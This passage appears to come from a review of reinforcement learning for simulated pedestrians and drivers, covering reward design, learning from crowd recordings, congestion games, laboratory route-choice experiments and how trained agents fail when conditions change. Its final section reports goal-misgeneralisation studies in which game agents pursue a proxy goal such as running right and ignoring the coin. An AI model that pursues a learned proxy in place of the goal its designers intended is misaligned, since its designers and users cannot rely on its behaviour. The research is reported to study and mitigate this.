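| Speeding penalty first, energy later | 58.2 | 95.0 | 111.0 |
| Energy and progress from the start | 74.6 | 105.6 | 85.1 |
| Energy without progress | 459.5 | 460.3 | 463.3 |
| Progress and a fixed preferred speed | 60.1 | 276.6 | 126.3 |
| Progress and a speeding penalty | 58.6 | 130.0 | 119.7 |

A reward that works well in one layout can do much worse at a bottleneck. Rewarding a fixed preferred speed worked almost as well as any other reward on the circle. At the narrow opening, it did nearly three times as badly as the best rewards, probably because agents there have to slow down and wait.

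In the moving-obstacle scenario, a car blocks the way until it passes. Agents trained with a speeding penalty tried to dash in front of it, while those trained with an energy-based reward from the start waited or set off behind it. Staged training did best in the other four scenarios but did worse here, because agents learned to dash in the first stage and then had trouble unlearning it.

The comparison favours rewards based on energy, since energy is also the measure of success. Some of the differences are small, such as the gap between the first two rewards in the table at the narrow opening, which is about the size of the uncertainty. Including the energy used to speed up and slow down had a clearer effect. On the circle, it halved the agents' average acceleration from 0.68 to 0.34 metres per second squared.

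### A reward for waiting

An energy reward penalizes agents less for waiting than for milling about, but it still penalizes waiting. In *Learning to Wait*, a conference poster with preliminary results, Ruprecht, Michelic and Preiner (2025) instead reward agents for waiting behind other people.

Each agent perceives its own velocity, its distance from the goal and the nearest person in each of seven sectors. It receives the position, velocity and desired direction of each of these people, although a real pedestrian would have to guess the desired direction. Its policy outputs two numbers 25 times a second, and a motion controller turns them into forces that move the agent. The agent doesn't know where in the building it is, so it has little chance to learn that a particular door usually jams and has to recognise a queue from the people around it.

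The reward has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

spacing = distance to the nearest person ÷ preferred distance

progress = ((cos θ + 1) ÷ 2)² × (1 − (1 − speed)⁴)

waiting = 1 − speed

goal = 1 − distance to the goal

Speed is a fraction of the agent's maximum, and the distance to the goal is a fraction of how far the agent can perceive. The angle θ (theta) lies between the direction in which the agent is moving and the one in which it wants to go. Spacing is 1 if the agent perceives nobody. The agent's situation determines which parts count:

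- Within 0.2 metres of the goal, the reward is the smaller of waiting and goal.
- On the way there, with somebody ahead who wants to go the same way, it is the smaller of spacing and waiting.
- On the way there with nobody like that ahead, it is the smaller of spacing and progress.

"The same way" means that the two desired directions differ by less than about 26 degrees. "Ahead" means within 60 degrees of the average of those directions. Because only the smaller value counts, an agent can't make up for crowding its neighbour by moving quickly. Ruprecht and colleagues multiply the result by 0.01 to keep training stable.

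Suppose an agent is behind a queue, moving at 10 per cent of its maximum speed, and the nearest person is at 70 per cent of the preferred distance. The spacing score is 0.7 and the waiting score is 0.9, so the reward is 0.7 (0.007 after scaling). If the agent speeds up to 80 per cent of its maximum speed, the waiting score and the reward both fall to 0.2.

For comparison, Ruprecht and colleagues trained agents whose reward was always the smaller of spacing and progress. In the same position, such an agent receives 0.34 for creeping forward, 0.7 for pushing on and nothing for stopping completely. An agent with the waiting term still receives 0.7 if it stops.

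The person at the front of a queue has nobody ahead going the same way, so the waiting term doesn't apply and the person earns more reward by walking on than by waiting. The queue can then move up.

An agent that earns reward only for spacing and progress has almost no reason to wait in order to prevent a jam half a minute later, even though a jam delays everyone in it. The discount factor is 0.99 per decision, and an agent makes 250 decisions in ten seconds. A delay ten seconds ahead therefore counts for only 8 per cent of its full value, and one 30 seconds ahead for about 0.05 per cent.

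The agents trained in groups of 32 in 50-second episodes. In some episodes, two blocks of 16 swapped places, with or without a bottleneck between them. In others, agents crossed a circle. Ruprecht and colleagues then tested the policies with 450 agents in two-way scenarios that differed from those in training. At the bottleneck, agents without the waiting term sped up, packed together and got stuck. Agents with the term kept more distance, passed through steadily and all reached their goals.

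In open space, waiting could delay arrival, possibly because the formula counts anyone an agent perceives ahead as someone to wait for, even with plenty of room between them. The agent may then slow down behind a person who isn't in its way.

The poster shows these results as curves from one comparison and doesn't report repeated training runs. It also doesn't compare the learned behaviour with a hand-written rule for waiting, although Ruprecht and colleagues had developed one in earlier work. When they ran the trained policies, they removed the randomness from the agents' actions, which may have made the jam worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had warned in 2022 that agents run this way can get stuck on one another. But both versions ran without randomness, so this doesn't explain why only one of them jammed.

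Ruprecht and colleagues do not claim that their agents move like humans. Real people may queue less patiently, or leave less space.

### Learning from recordings of real crowds

The rewards described so far are based on a designer's idea of good walking. Real pedestrians also stroll, stop to talk and change their minds, and writing a separate reward term for each behavior would be hard. Several researchers have instead derived rewards from recordings of real crowds.

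In *GREIL-Crowds*, Charalambous, Pettré and colleagues (2023) reward an agent for being in situations that are common in a recording of a crowd. They describe each recorded moment from one person's point of view with 36 numbers, which cover the person's speed, how far their velocity differs from the one they want, and the distance and relative velocity of the nearest neighbour in each of 11 sectors. During training, the program compares the agent's situation with the recorded ones and rates it as more typical if many of them are similar. The reward is the share of recorded moments that are less typical, so an agent in a more typical situation than 70 per cent of the recording earns 0.7. Rare behaviour, such as stopping to answer a phone, earns little but is not penalised.

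For comparison, Charalambous and colleagues also trained agents with the same perception but a conventional reward for progress, arrival and avoiding collisions. Those agents took similar paths but moved as fast as they could and formed no groups. Agents trained on a recording of 148 people in a street walked in groups without being told which people belonged together. They also joined and left groups, wandered and sometimes stopped suddenly.

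The recordings contain no real congestion, since flow rises almost in proportion to density throughout. Charalambous and colleagues say that they do not deal with very dense crowds or bottlenecks. If one of their agents got into a jam, its situation would be unlike anything in the recording whether it queued or pushed. It would receive almost no reward in both cases, so it would have little reason to prefer either.

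Training a policy on a small recording causes problems even in sparse crowds. One recording showed eight people walking about and stopping to chat. The policy trained on it made 40 agents in a new scene run around without ever stopping next to each other.

Panayiotou, Aristidou and Charalambous (2025), in *CEDRL*, used more data, with 1,194 paths from 19.5 minutes of video of a shopping street and a university campus. Each agent imitates one real pedestrian and earns a higher score the closer it stays to that person's position, speed and direction. Position counts for half of the score and the other two for a quarter each. The score uses the square root of each difference, so even small errors lower it noticeably. An agent 5 centimetres from its pedestrian scores 0.9 for position, and one 80 centimetres away scores 0.6.

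Panayiotou and colleagues at first let the agent perceive its pedestrian for 75 per cent of the walk, then gradually reduce this to zero so that the agent has to decide for itself. They also rate each recorded path by how much the person changed speed and direction, strayed from the straight line and stayed with other people. The agent receives this rating as an input. After training, a user can set the rating low to simulate people who walk straight to their goals, or high to simulate people who wander and stop.

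These crowds matched the recorded relation between density and flow better than agents trained with Lee and colleagues' reward, whose flow was too high because they headed straight for their goals. The resulting crowds also did fairly well on two recordings that Panayiotou and colleagues kept out of training, although in one of them the flow was too low at low and medium densities.

CEDRL uses a hand-written method called reciprocal velocity obstacles to keep its agents from colliding with each other. The method adjusts the velocities they choose, so the way they squeeze past each other in a tight space depends a good deal on a rule that wasn't learned from recordings of real pedestrians. When Panayiotou and colleagues replaced the method with a penalty for collisions and retrained the agents, the collision rate rose from zero to 0.015, compared with 0.001 in the recording, and the agents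 turned almost three times as much. Even with the hand-written method, they had turned about four times as much as the real pedestrians.

The choice of recordings also affects what agents learn. Many people in the campus videos stand still because they are talking. An agent can learn from them to stop near other people, but that is a different skill from waiting for a doorway to clear. Panayiotou and colleagues add that the data may lack rarer interactions, and that agents may struggle when the right behaviour depends on what their neighbours are doing.

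Both methods also train agents among replayed pedestrians, who follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. An agent that cuts in front of a replayed person doesn't slow that person down, so it can't learn how its own movements contribute to congestion.

Some researchers add human judgement or new objectives to what their agents learn. *Learning Crowd Motion Dynamics with Crowds* uses votes from the public to find the simulated behaviour that people prefer. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Crowd Generation Through World-Model Planning*, let a user add an objective while the simulation is running, without retraining. Their program learns from video how pedestrians move, predicts the results of several possible steps, and picks one that looks realistic and suits the user's objective, such as keeping people away from a construction site. A user could presumably discourage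 crowding at a door this way, but the tests cover only areas that people should avoid or approach.

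## Training many agents at the same time

Agents that learn at the same time change their behaviour from one run to the next, unlike replayed pedestrians, so the congestion that one agent has learned to avoid may move elsewhere.

### Why the best route keeps changing

*Reinforcement learning for route choice in an abstract traffic scenario*, by Tavares and Bazzan, describes how each driver adapts to the others, who adapt in turn, so the first driver has to adapt again. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. The same action leads to different results over time, even though nothing in the building or road network has changed.

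In the two-corridor example, suppose 60 people have just used corridor A and 30 of them switch to B because it was faster. The time through A then drops from 44 seconds to 32, and the time through B rises from 38 to 44, so B is no longer the faster corridor.

Even a small number of learners is enough to cause problems. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 drivers choosing between two routes. Drivers on the shorter route must give way where it meets the longer one. If all the drivers take the shorter route, they need 53.1 seconds on average, and no driver gains by switching. If all take the longer route, they need 65.9 seconds, but still no driver gains by switching, because a lone driver on the shorter route would have to wait for the others to pass.

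When a single self-driving car replaced one of the drivers, every learning method the researchers tried soon found the best route. They then replaced ten drivers at once, starting from the faster arrangement, and tested seven methods. Five still hadn't settled after thousands of simulated days, and their average travel times were between 67.0 and 71.8 seconds, worse than if everyone had used the slower route. The other two, both versions of PPO, did settle, with averages of 54.0 and 57.4 seconds, but took a long time. With some methods, problems began at only three to five learners.

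Exploration also distorts the congestion that agents record. Suppose the building also has a narrow staircase, which takes 45 + 2z seconds when z people use it. A lone walker would need 47 seconds, so nobody should take it while the corridors take 40. But if each of the 100 walkers picks one of the three routes at random 15 per cent of the time, about five will be on the staircase in a typical run, and each will record 55 seconds. With five fewer people in total, the corridors will seem slightly faster than they are once exploration stops.

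Developers therefore often reduce exploration during training. The Q-learners in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) explore less and less over 10,000 rounds, and the system goes through a temporary early phase while exploration is high. An agent soon corrects what it learned in that phase about the routes it still uses, but its Q-table keeps the old estimates for routes it has since abandoned.

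### Separate learners or one shared policy

In Martínez Gil's experiment with two exits, every agent learned its own policy. Developers can instead give all agents copies of one policy and train it on all the agents' experience. A run with 100 walkers then provides 100 trips for training the shared policy, whereas 100 separate learners get one trip each. New agents can also join without training.

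Sharing a policy works well for avoiding collisions, because each agent sees different neighbours and responds differently, but it is harder to use for choosing routes. If all 100 walkers stand in the same hall, perceive the same things and always take the action their policy rates highest, they will all choose the same corridor. Walkers that learn separately can specialise, because chance differences in their early trips may lead 50 to prefer corridor A and 50 to prefer corridor B.

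One way for a shared policy to divide the crowd is to choose at random, sending each walker to corridor A with probability 0.5. The number in A then varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5, and the average trip takes about 40.15 seconds, barely longer than at the equal-time split. But if the developers freeze the policy and remove the randomness, as Ruprecht and colleagues did with their walking agents, a probability of 0.51 for corridor A sends every walker there, and each trip takes 60 seconds.

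The alternative is to give agents different observations, such as their starting positions. *RouteRL* lets users add each driver's departure time to that driver's observations, which its developers recommend for shared policies. Even a policy that takes the whole crowd's distribution as input needs such a difference, or some randomness, to send people in the same place to different corridors.

In *centralised training*, each agent acts on its own observations, but during training the program also uses information about the whole group. This helps the learning method better account for the other agents' behaviour, but it didn't determine which methods settled in the test with ten self-driving cars. Of the two that settled, one trained centrally and the other treated every car as a separate learner. The five that failed also included both kinds.

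### What can happen in two corridors

The simplest rule is to take whichever corridor was faster yesterday. If everyone was in A yesterday, A took 60 seconds and the empty corridor B would have taken 30, so today everyone goes to B. The trip now takes 50 seconds, while A would have taken 20, so tomorrow everyone returns to A. The crowd alternates between 60 and 50 seconds and never reaches the 40 seconds that would be possible if it split between the two corridors.

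Live information can produce the same swings within a single day. In *The impact of real-time information in a two-route scenario using agent-based simulation*, Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues (2002) modelled drivers choosing between two routes, some of them following current traffic information. Travel times from cars that have just arrived reflect the road as it was when those cars set out, so more drivers keep choosing the route that looks faster until the first of them finish the trip and report that it has become slow. Then the drivers who follow the information switch to the other route. Similarly, if two people a second enter a corridor in a building and take 40 seconds to walk through it, a sign showing the latest completed trip time doesn't account for the 80 people who have entered since that trip began. Feuz and Allan suspected this kind of switching among their fully informed evacuees.

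The swings disappear if people switch one at a time. Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, showed why, using what is now known as a *potential function*. Imagine that people enter the corridors one after another and each writes down the travel time at the moment of joining. With x people in A and y in B, the potential is the sum of everything they have written:

potential = (20 + 0.4 × 1) + … + (20 + 0.4x) + (30 + 0.2 × 1) + … + (30 + 0.2y)

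With 60 people in A and 40 in B, the potential is 3,296. If one person moves from A to B, A loses its last entry, 44, and B gains an entry of 38.2. The potential falls by 5.8, the number of seconds that person saves. The same is true of every switch, so whenever somebody saves time by switching, the potential falls. It can't fall forever, because there are only 101 ways to divide the crowd between the corridors. Switching must therefore stop, which happens at 50 people in each corridor, where the potential is 3,265 and both trips take 40 seconds.

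Several people can switch corridors at once without causing swings, as long as not too many do. Suppose one person leaves the slower corridor each day for every second of difference in travel time. If corridor A starts with 60 people, the number there falls to 54, then to about 52, then to about 51. If four people switched for every second of difference, they would overshoot. Starting one person away from the equal-time split, the corridors would be 1.4 people away on the other side the next day, then about two away on the original side, and the swings would keep growing. In this example, swings grow when more than three and a third people switch per second of difference.

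A planner who could assign people to corridors would send 42 through A and 58 through B. The trips would take 36.8 and 41.6 seconds, for an average of 39.6, which is lower than with either the swings or the equal-time split. But anyone in B could save 4.4 seconds by moving to A, so people who are free to choose will move until the two times are equal and the average is back at 40.

### What selfish choices cost

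The planner's advantage in the example is only 1 per cent. In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2002) proved that when nobody can save time by switching routes, the total travel time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. This limit applies to networks in which each travel time rises in a straight line with the number of people, as it does in both corridors. The proof treats travellers as a steady flow in which each individual has a negligible effect, and assumes that they all know the travel times and take the fastest route. If travel times rise more steeply, the ratio can be much larger, but the paper also proves that the total is no higher than the lowest possible total for twice as many travellers.

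A network known as Braess's paradox reaches the limit of 4/3. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) uses a version with two routes. Each route has a fixed stretch that always takes 1 unit of time and a variable stretch that takes between 0 and 1, depending on the share of travellers using it. Half the travellers take each route, and everyone needs 1.5 units. Adding a shortcut between the two variable stretches lets travellers avoid both fixed ones. The shortcut looks faster to each traveller, so everyone takes it and needs 2 units, and closing it would save them all time.

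Agents can learn to take account of the delay they cause. With 50 people in each corridor, a walker in A adds 0.4 seconds to each of the 49 other trips there, or 19.6 seconds in total, while a walker in B adds only 9.8 seconds in total. If the reward penalised this delay as heavily as the walker's own travel time, about 42 people would end up in A, as the planner wants.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested such a reward in a simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt with 1,035 vehicles. They measured the delay a car causes by rerunning the day without it and comparing everyone else's travel times. Human drivers first learned their routes over 300 simulated days. Self-driving cars then replaced 40 per cent of them and learned separately for 10,000 days. When these cars considered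 only their own travel times, those times fell by 3.7 per cent, but the remaining drivers' times rose by 1.7 per cent. When the reward also included the delay caused to others, with a weight of 0.1, the drivers' times rose by only 1.1 per cent and the self-driving cars did as well as before.

A higher weight didn't bring the city closer to the planner's ideal. At a weight of 0.2, the human drivers gained a little more, but the self-driving cars lost 1.3 percentage points and traffic as a whole slowed. This may be because removing one car from a detailed simulation slightly changes many other travel times by chance, and the penalty adds up all of these changes. The method also takes a lot of computation, with over four million extra simulation runs.

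The reward also creates a fairness problem. In one test, only the 10 per cent of self-driving cars with the largest effect on traffic received it. Their trips were 0.2 per cent longer than before, while those of the selfish self-driving cars were 4.2 per cent shorter, so an owner would have little reason to choose the considerate setting.

Rewarding agents only for avoiding crowded places does not work as well as measuring their delay. Tavares and Bazzan trained 1,001 drivers with a reward whose weights on travel time and free road space could be varied. Drivers rewarded only for free space took longer than they expected, and more roads became congested than when drivers were rewarded only for short travel times. Some drivers avoided crowded roads until they reached a junction with only one suitable road left, which they all then had to use.

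### When learning settles and when it cycles

The two-corridor example is a *congestion game*, in which people choose among shared routes and each route's travel time depends only on how many people use it. Rosenthal's argument guarantees that every such game has at least one division of people among the routes in which nobody gains by switching alone, and that people will reach one if they switch one at a time and only when switching actually saves them time. Learning agents usually meet neither condition, because they update together and act on estimates that may be wrong.

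Small details of the learning rule can then affect whether the agents settle. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, studied agents that hold a probability for each route and multiply it after every round by a factor that is smaller for slower routes. If the factor is 1 − ε × travel time, the agents settle at an equilibrium for any learning rate ε that keeps the factor positive. If it is (1 − ε) to the power of the travel time, which is almost the same for small ε, even two agents with two routes can cycle forever or behave chaotically. These agents also learn how long the routes they didn't take would have taken, which a walker usually can't know.

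Carissimo and colleagues examined how much this missing knowledge matters. Their Q-learners in the Braess network explore at a constant rate and either settle at the equilibrium, where everyone takes the shortcut, or cycle. In a cycle, many agents suddenly abandon the shortcut, travel times improve, and the population then drifts back to it. The cycles arise from delay, because an agent updates its estimate of a route only when it uses that route. An agent that explores on one trip in twenty, choosing at random between two corridors, tries the corridor it rates lower only once in forty trips on average, and relies on an old estimate in between.

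Agents that learned quickly from their own trips and slowly about other routes tended to cycle, but when these rates were reversed, they settled at the equilibrium. In this network the cycles were better for everyone on average, because the equilibrium is so poor. But each agent did better by learning more slowly from its own trips and faster about other routes, so competing designers would choose settings that end the cycles. In the two-corridor example, agents have much less to gain by leaving the equilibrium, and swings mostly waste time.

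Agents can shorten the delay by sharing what they know. In *Using Car to Infrastructure Communication to Accelerate Learning in Route Choice* (dos Santos, Bazzan and Baumgardt, 2021), simulated cars report their travel times to devices at junctions, which pass averages of recent reports on to cars about to choose a road. A car can then update its estimates for roads it hasn't tried, which sped up learning in the simulations. But the averages still describe past trips, and they change more slowly when the devices keep more past reports.

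Learning can also settle into a state that leaves some people worse off than others. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* simulates 200 Q-learners, half from each of two starting points, over 10,000 rounds in which they explore less and less. On a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro, agents with equal learning rates eventually reached the equilibrium, although the gap between the two groups kept oscillating after a new line opened. When one group learned faster than the other, it benefited more from the new connections. With another, hypothetical line added, some combinations of learning rates kept the system from reaching the equilibrium. The agents represent train passengers, but the model contains only travel times that rise with crowding, so the result could also apply to a station where regular commuters discover a new passage before occasional visitors do.

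### People choosing between two routes

Laboratory experiments show how far real people resemble these learners. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2m minutes with m people on it, and the side road took 12 + 3s minutes with s people on it. With 12 people on the main road and 6 on the side road, both took 30 minutes, and anyone who switched alone would have travelled two or three minutes longer. Participants earned more money for shorter trips. In six sessions they learned only their own travel time after each round, and in another six they learned the times on both roads.

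The average numbers on the two roads came very close to 12 and 6, but people kept switching roads, and the numbers still fluctuated at the end. When participants knew both travel times, they switched less often and the numbers fluctuated slightly less. People who switched more tended to earn less. Some participants left a road after a slow trip, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to leave. A crowd of simulated agents that settles exactly at the split where both roads take the same time is therefore steadier than these people were, but the average numbers alone would not show the difference.

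Small groups can do better than the equal-time split. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005) had groups of two or four people choose between two routes for hundreds of rounds. At first the players tended towards equal travel times. Later, many groups began to take turns on the better route, which was fair and minimized total travel time. In the two-corridor example, taking turns could reduce everyone's average travel time to 39.6 seconds, but 100 people would have to coordinate their routes each day to save less than half a second each. Strangers leaving a stadium have no chance to establish this pattern.

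### Learning drivers in simulated cities

Simulations of whole towns test whether learning still works when hundreds of vehicles share many routes. *URB* contains 29 real road networks. In its main test, human drivers learn their routes first. Self-driving cars then replace 40 per cent of the drivers and train for 6,000 simulated days with one of four learning methods. The table shows average travel times in minutes, taken from the best of three runs for each method.

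| Town | Human drivers before the change | Cars using the best learning method | Cars always taking the route that is fastest when empty | Cars choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

The learning cars did better than the human drivers only in St. Arnoult, the smallest of the three towns, and there only in two of the three runs of one method. In all three towns they did worse than cars that ignored congestion. Ignoring congestion works in St. Arnoult and Provins because it adds little to trips there. In Ingolstadt, the busiest network, cars that ignored congestion had longer trips than the human drivers, and the learning cars' trips were longer still.

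In the 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues, separate learners did shorten their trips on the same Ingolstadt network with the same share of self-driving cars, so these results don't prove that separate learners fail in a city of this size. Those learners trained for 10,000 days instead of 6,000, used a different method and received an estimate of the current travel time on each route. The number of learners may also matter. Separate Q-learning was the best method tested in a demonstration of RouteRL with 20 learning cars among 100 vehicles in Ingolstadt, but it did about as badly as choosing at random in URB's much larger test.

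RouteRL also reports that self-driving cars in a simulation of Manhattan arrived earlier than human drivers, but their lead was smaller when they made up 20 per cent of the traffic than when they made up 12.5 per cent.

All of these city simulations model vehicles, and their travel times and success rates don't carry over to pedestrians. The drivers choose a route once a day and follow it to the end. Pedestrians can leave a queue at any time, which gives them more chances to correct a bad split between routes, but also to all switch at once. The drivers also repeat the same trip at the same time for thousands of days. A commuter in a station may come close to this, but a visitor in an evacuation has not had that practice.

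The mathematics of congestion games must also be applied with care, because it assumes that the time a route takes depends only on how many people choose it. In a building, two corridors may lead to the same door, so a crowd in one delays people in the other, much as the give-way rule does in the network with 22 drivers. People walking in opposite directions share the same floor, and someone who reaches a door before the queue forms gets through faster than someone who arrives a minute later. Where these effects are strong, Rosenthal's potential function may not exist, and there may be several stable divisions of the crowd between routes, some much slower than others. Learning walkers could then settle into a slow one and stay there, because none of them would save time by changing route alone.

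## How a trained agent comes to depend on past conditions

Walkers can also stay on a slow route because the faster one used to be jammed and they haven't found out that it has cleared.

Relying on the past is often sensible. Suppose a staircase that an agent can't see jams on 95 of every 100 working days because a large office closes at five o'clock. The jam delays the agent by a minute, and taking another staircase adds 20 seconds. An agent that always takes the detour saves an average of 0.95 × 60 − 20 = 37 seconds per trip. It loses 20 seconds on each of the five quiet days, but the detour was still the better choice given what it knew. The same is true whenever the staircase jams on more than one day in three.

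If the office moves away and the staircase jams on only five days in 100, the same detour loses 17 seconds per trip. Past congestion is good evidence of future congestion only while its causes persist. A narrow door will probably still be narrow next year, but a timetable can change overnight. An agent that has stored only the usual delay can't tell whether the door or the timetable caused it.

A trained agent can go wrong in four ways when conditions change. Its estimates may be out of date, it may have memorised the layout, it may respond to a cue that merely coincided with congestion, or it may depend on other walkers behaving as they did in training. An outdated estimate was correct when the agent learned it, but the other three problems are forms of overfitting, so the policy was flawed before conditions changed. Most of the controlled evidence for them comes from games, mazes and robots.

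### Estimates that go out of date

Suppose an agent has stored travel times of 60 seconds for a north corridor and 45 seconds for a south corridor. The north corridor was slow because of building work, which has now finished, and the trip takes 25 seconds. With Feuz and Allan's update rule and a learning rate α of 0.2, each visit moves the stored time a fifth of the way towards 25:

after one visit: 60 + 0.2 × (25 − 60) = 53

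after two visits: 53 + 0.2 × (25 − 53) = 47.4

after three visits: 47.4 + 0.2 × (25 − 47.4) = 42.9

The agent prefers the north corridor after three visits, but it rarely goes there. If it chooses at random on 15 per cent of its trips, it takes the north corridor on half of those, or 7.5 per cent of all trips. Three visits therefore take 3 ÷ 0.075 = 40 trips on average. By then the agent has walked through the south corridor about 37 times and lost 20 seconds each time, or about 12 minutes. The number of trips needed varies widely by chance, and about 41 per cent of agents would still prefer the south corridor after 40 trips, and about 6 per cent after 80.

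The learning rate also affects how quickly the agent changes its preference. With α at 0.5, the agent changes its preference after one visit, which takes 13 trips on average. With α at 0.1, it needs six visits and about 80 trips. With a frozen policy, it never changes its preference.

An agent responds much sooner when its usual route gets worse. If the south corridor slowed to 90 seconds while the north corridor stayed at 60, two trips would raise the south corridor's stored time from 45 to 61.2 seconds, and the agent would switch. Outdated estimates are therefore most likely to persist for routes that have improved.

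The figure of 40 trips applies only to a corridor that the agent can't check from its usual route. Feuz and Allan's agents update their estimates for paths they can see from a doorway without walking along them, so three ordinary trips past a clear corridor could be enough. The calculation also assumes that the north corridor keeps taking 25 seconds. In a crowd of learning agents, walking it would take longer again as others returned to it.

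Stored travel times can go out of date even in a simulator without learning agents. PTV Group's *Route choice method using the Travel time criterion* describes one method in Vissim, which compares routes by the average travel time of the last ten pedestrians to finish each one (users can change this default). If pedestrians stop using a route, its average stays the same even if the route is now clear.

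An outdated estimate shows up as a delay that gradually wears off. Agents that are still learning return to the improved corridor a few at a time, and sooner if they explore more. In a model with a table or a map, a researcher can also compare the stored time with the real one.

### A layout stored as coordinates

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that their agents inferred where the walls were from their own position on the map. An agent can learn the route to a door the same way. In *Deep reinforcement learning with a particle dynamics environment applied to emergency evacuation*, Zhang, Chai and Lykotrafitis (2020) trained an agent to leave a room measuring 10 metres by 10 metres. The agent lost 0.1 points for every tenth of a second inside. Its neural network received four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, and rated eight possible directions.

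Zhang and colleagues then copied the network into 80 agents and used forces from the social force model to keep them apart. In a room with one exit, these agents took about as long to get out as agents that the social force model steered straight towards the door. When a concave obstacle stood in front of the exit, the trained agents walked around it, while agents following the social force model could get trapped.

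The network doesn't receive the positions of the door and the obstacle, so it can only have stored them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the door moved to the opposite wall, the network would, without further training, receive the same four numbers as before and rate the same direction highest, so the agents would walk to where the door used to be. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network for new layouts instead of testing the old one on them. They acknowledge that treating the room as static is a limitation, since a fire can change which exits and paths are available. Crowd experiments that move an exit after training without retraining the network are hard to find, but the result here follows from the network's inputs.

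An agent can also learn which coordinates were crowded without learning why. Suppose an agent that receives only its position, like the one Geng and colleagues trained, learns to walk through a station where a kiosk narrows the left side of the hall and people queue behind it. It learns to keep right. If the kiosk moves to the right, the agent still keeps right and walks into the new queue.

Agents can memorise places even if they don't receive coordinates. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) examines how many different places an agent needs to train in before it copes equally well with new ones. The study doesn't involve crowds. In the task closest to finding a way through a building, an agent has 500 steps to reach a goal in a random maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. It sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, but its network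 has a memory. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator without further training. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Mazes in the training set | Training mazes solved | New mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| 128,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

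When the agents trained on 1,000 mazes, they did much better on those than on new ones. The gap disappeared only at around 100,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues found a similar gap in CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99 per cent of them but only 67 per cent of new levels. The network's design also mattered. After training on 4,000 levels, one type of network solved 96 per cent of new levels and a simpler type solved 78 per cent.

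We can't infer from these numbers how many buildings a simulated pedestrian would need to train in, because a pedestrian's task and perception are different. But many crowd agents train in only one building, and their scores there can't show whether they have learned to find exits in general or only that building's exits. This doesn't matter if the building stays the same and nobody uses the agents elsewhere.

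Some recent designs train agents in more varied conditions. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains a pedestrian on road crossings that differ in length, location and number of lanes. However, all the crossings are on one map, and the paper suggests further training to adapt the pedestrian to other maps or traffic conditions.

An agent shows that it has memorised a layout when it walks towards a door that is no longer there, or around an obstacle that has been removed. Moving the whole building ten metres along the coordinate grid would reveal the same dependence, because an agent that relies on coordinates would get lost, while one that finds its way by what it perceives around it would not be affected.

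### A cue that used to go with congestion

An agent can perceive everything it needs and still respond to the wrong information. Suppose an agent in a station can see two staircases and knows the time. In training, the east staircase always jams after 17:30, when the commuter trains arrive, so the agent learns to use the west staircase, which takes 20 seconds longer. It could have learned either "avoid a crowded staircase" or "avoid the east staircase after 17:30", because both rules earn the same reward in training. On a public holiday, the east staircase is empty at 17:45, but an agent that learned the second rule still goes west.

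Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced failures of this kind in games. They distinguish an agent that loses its skill in new conditions, for example by getting stuck, from one that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal, and they call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The term describes behaviour, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that the agent need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

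In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels like this, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the end wall passable, the agents ran through it in all 114 cases in which they reached it.

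This also limits what we can conclude from Cobbe and colleagues' results. Their new levels had the coin at the end too, so an agent could solve nearly all of them without having learned to look for coins. Similarly, a simulated pedestrian could do well in a thousand different stations and still avoid the east staircase for the wrong reason, if the east staircase was the crowded one in all of them.

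Similar failures occurred in other tasks. An agent that had trained with cheese in the top right corner of every maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward did not favour colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up cues that are easier to learn than the intended goal. In the station, the agent receives the time as a single number but has to work out how crowded a staircase is from many moving people.

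A few counterexamples in training can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. But 2 per cent isn't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the misleading one required different behaviour. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents kept pursuing the misleading goal in two of the three tasks until this share reached about 10 per cent, while in the third about 1 per cent was enough.

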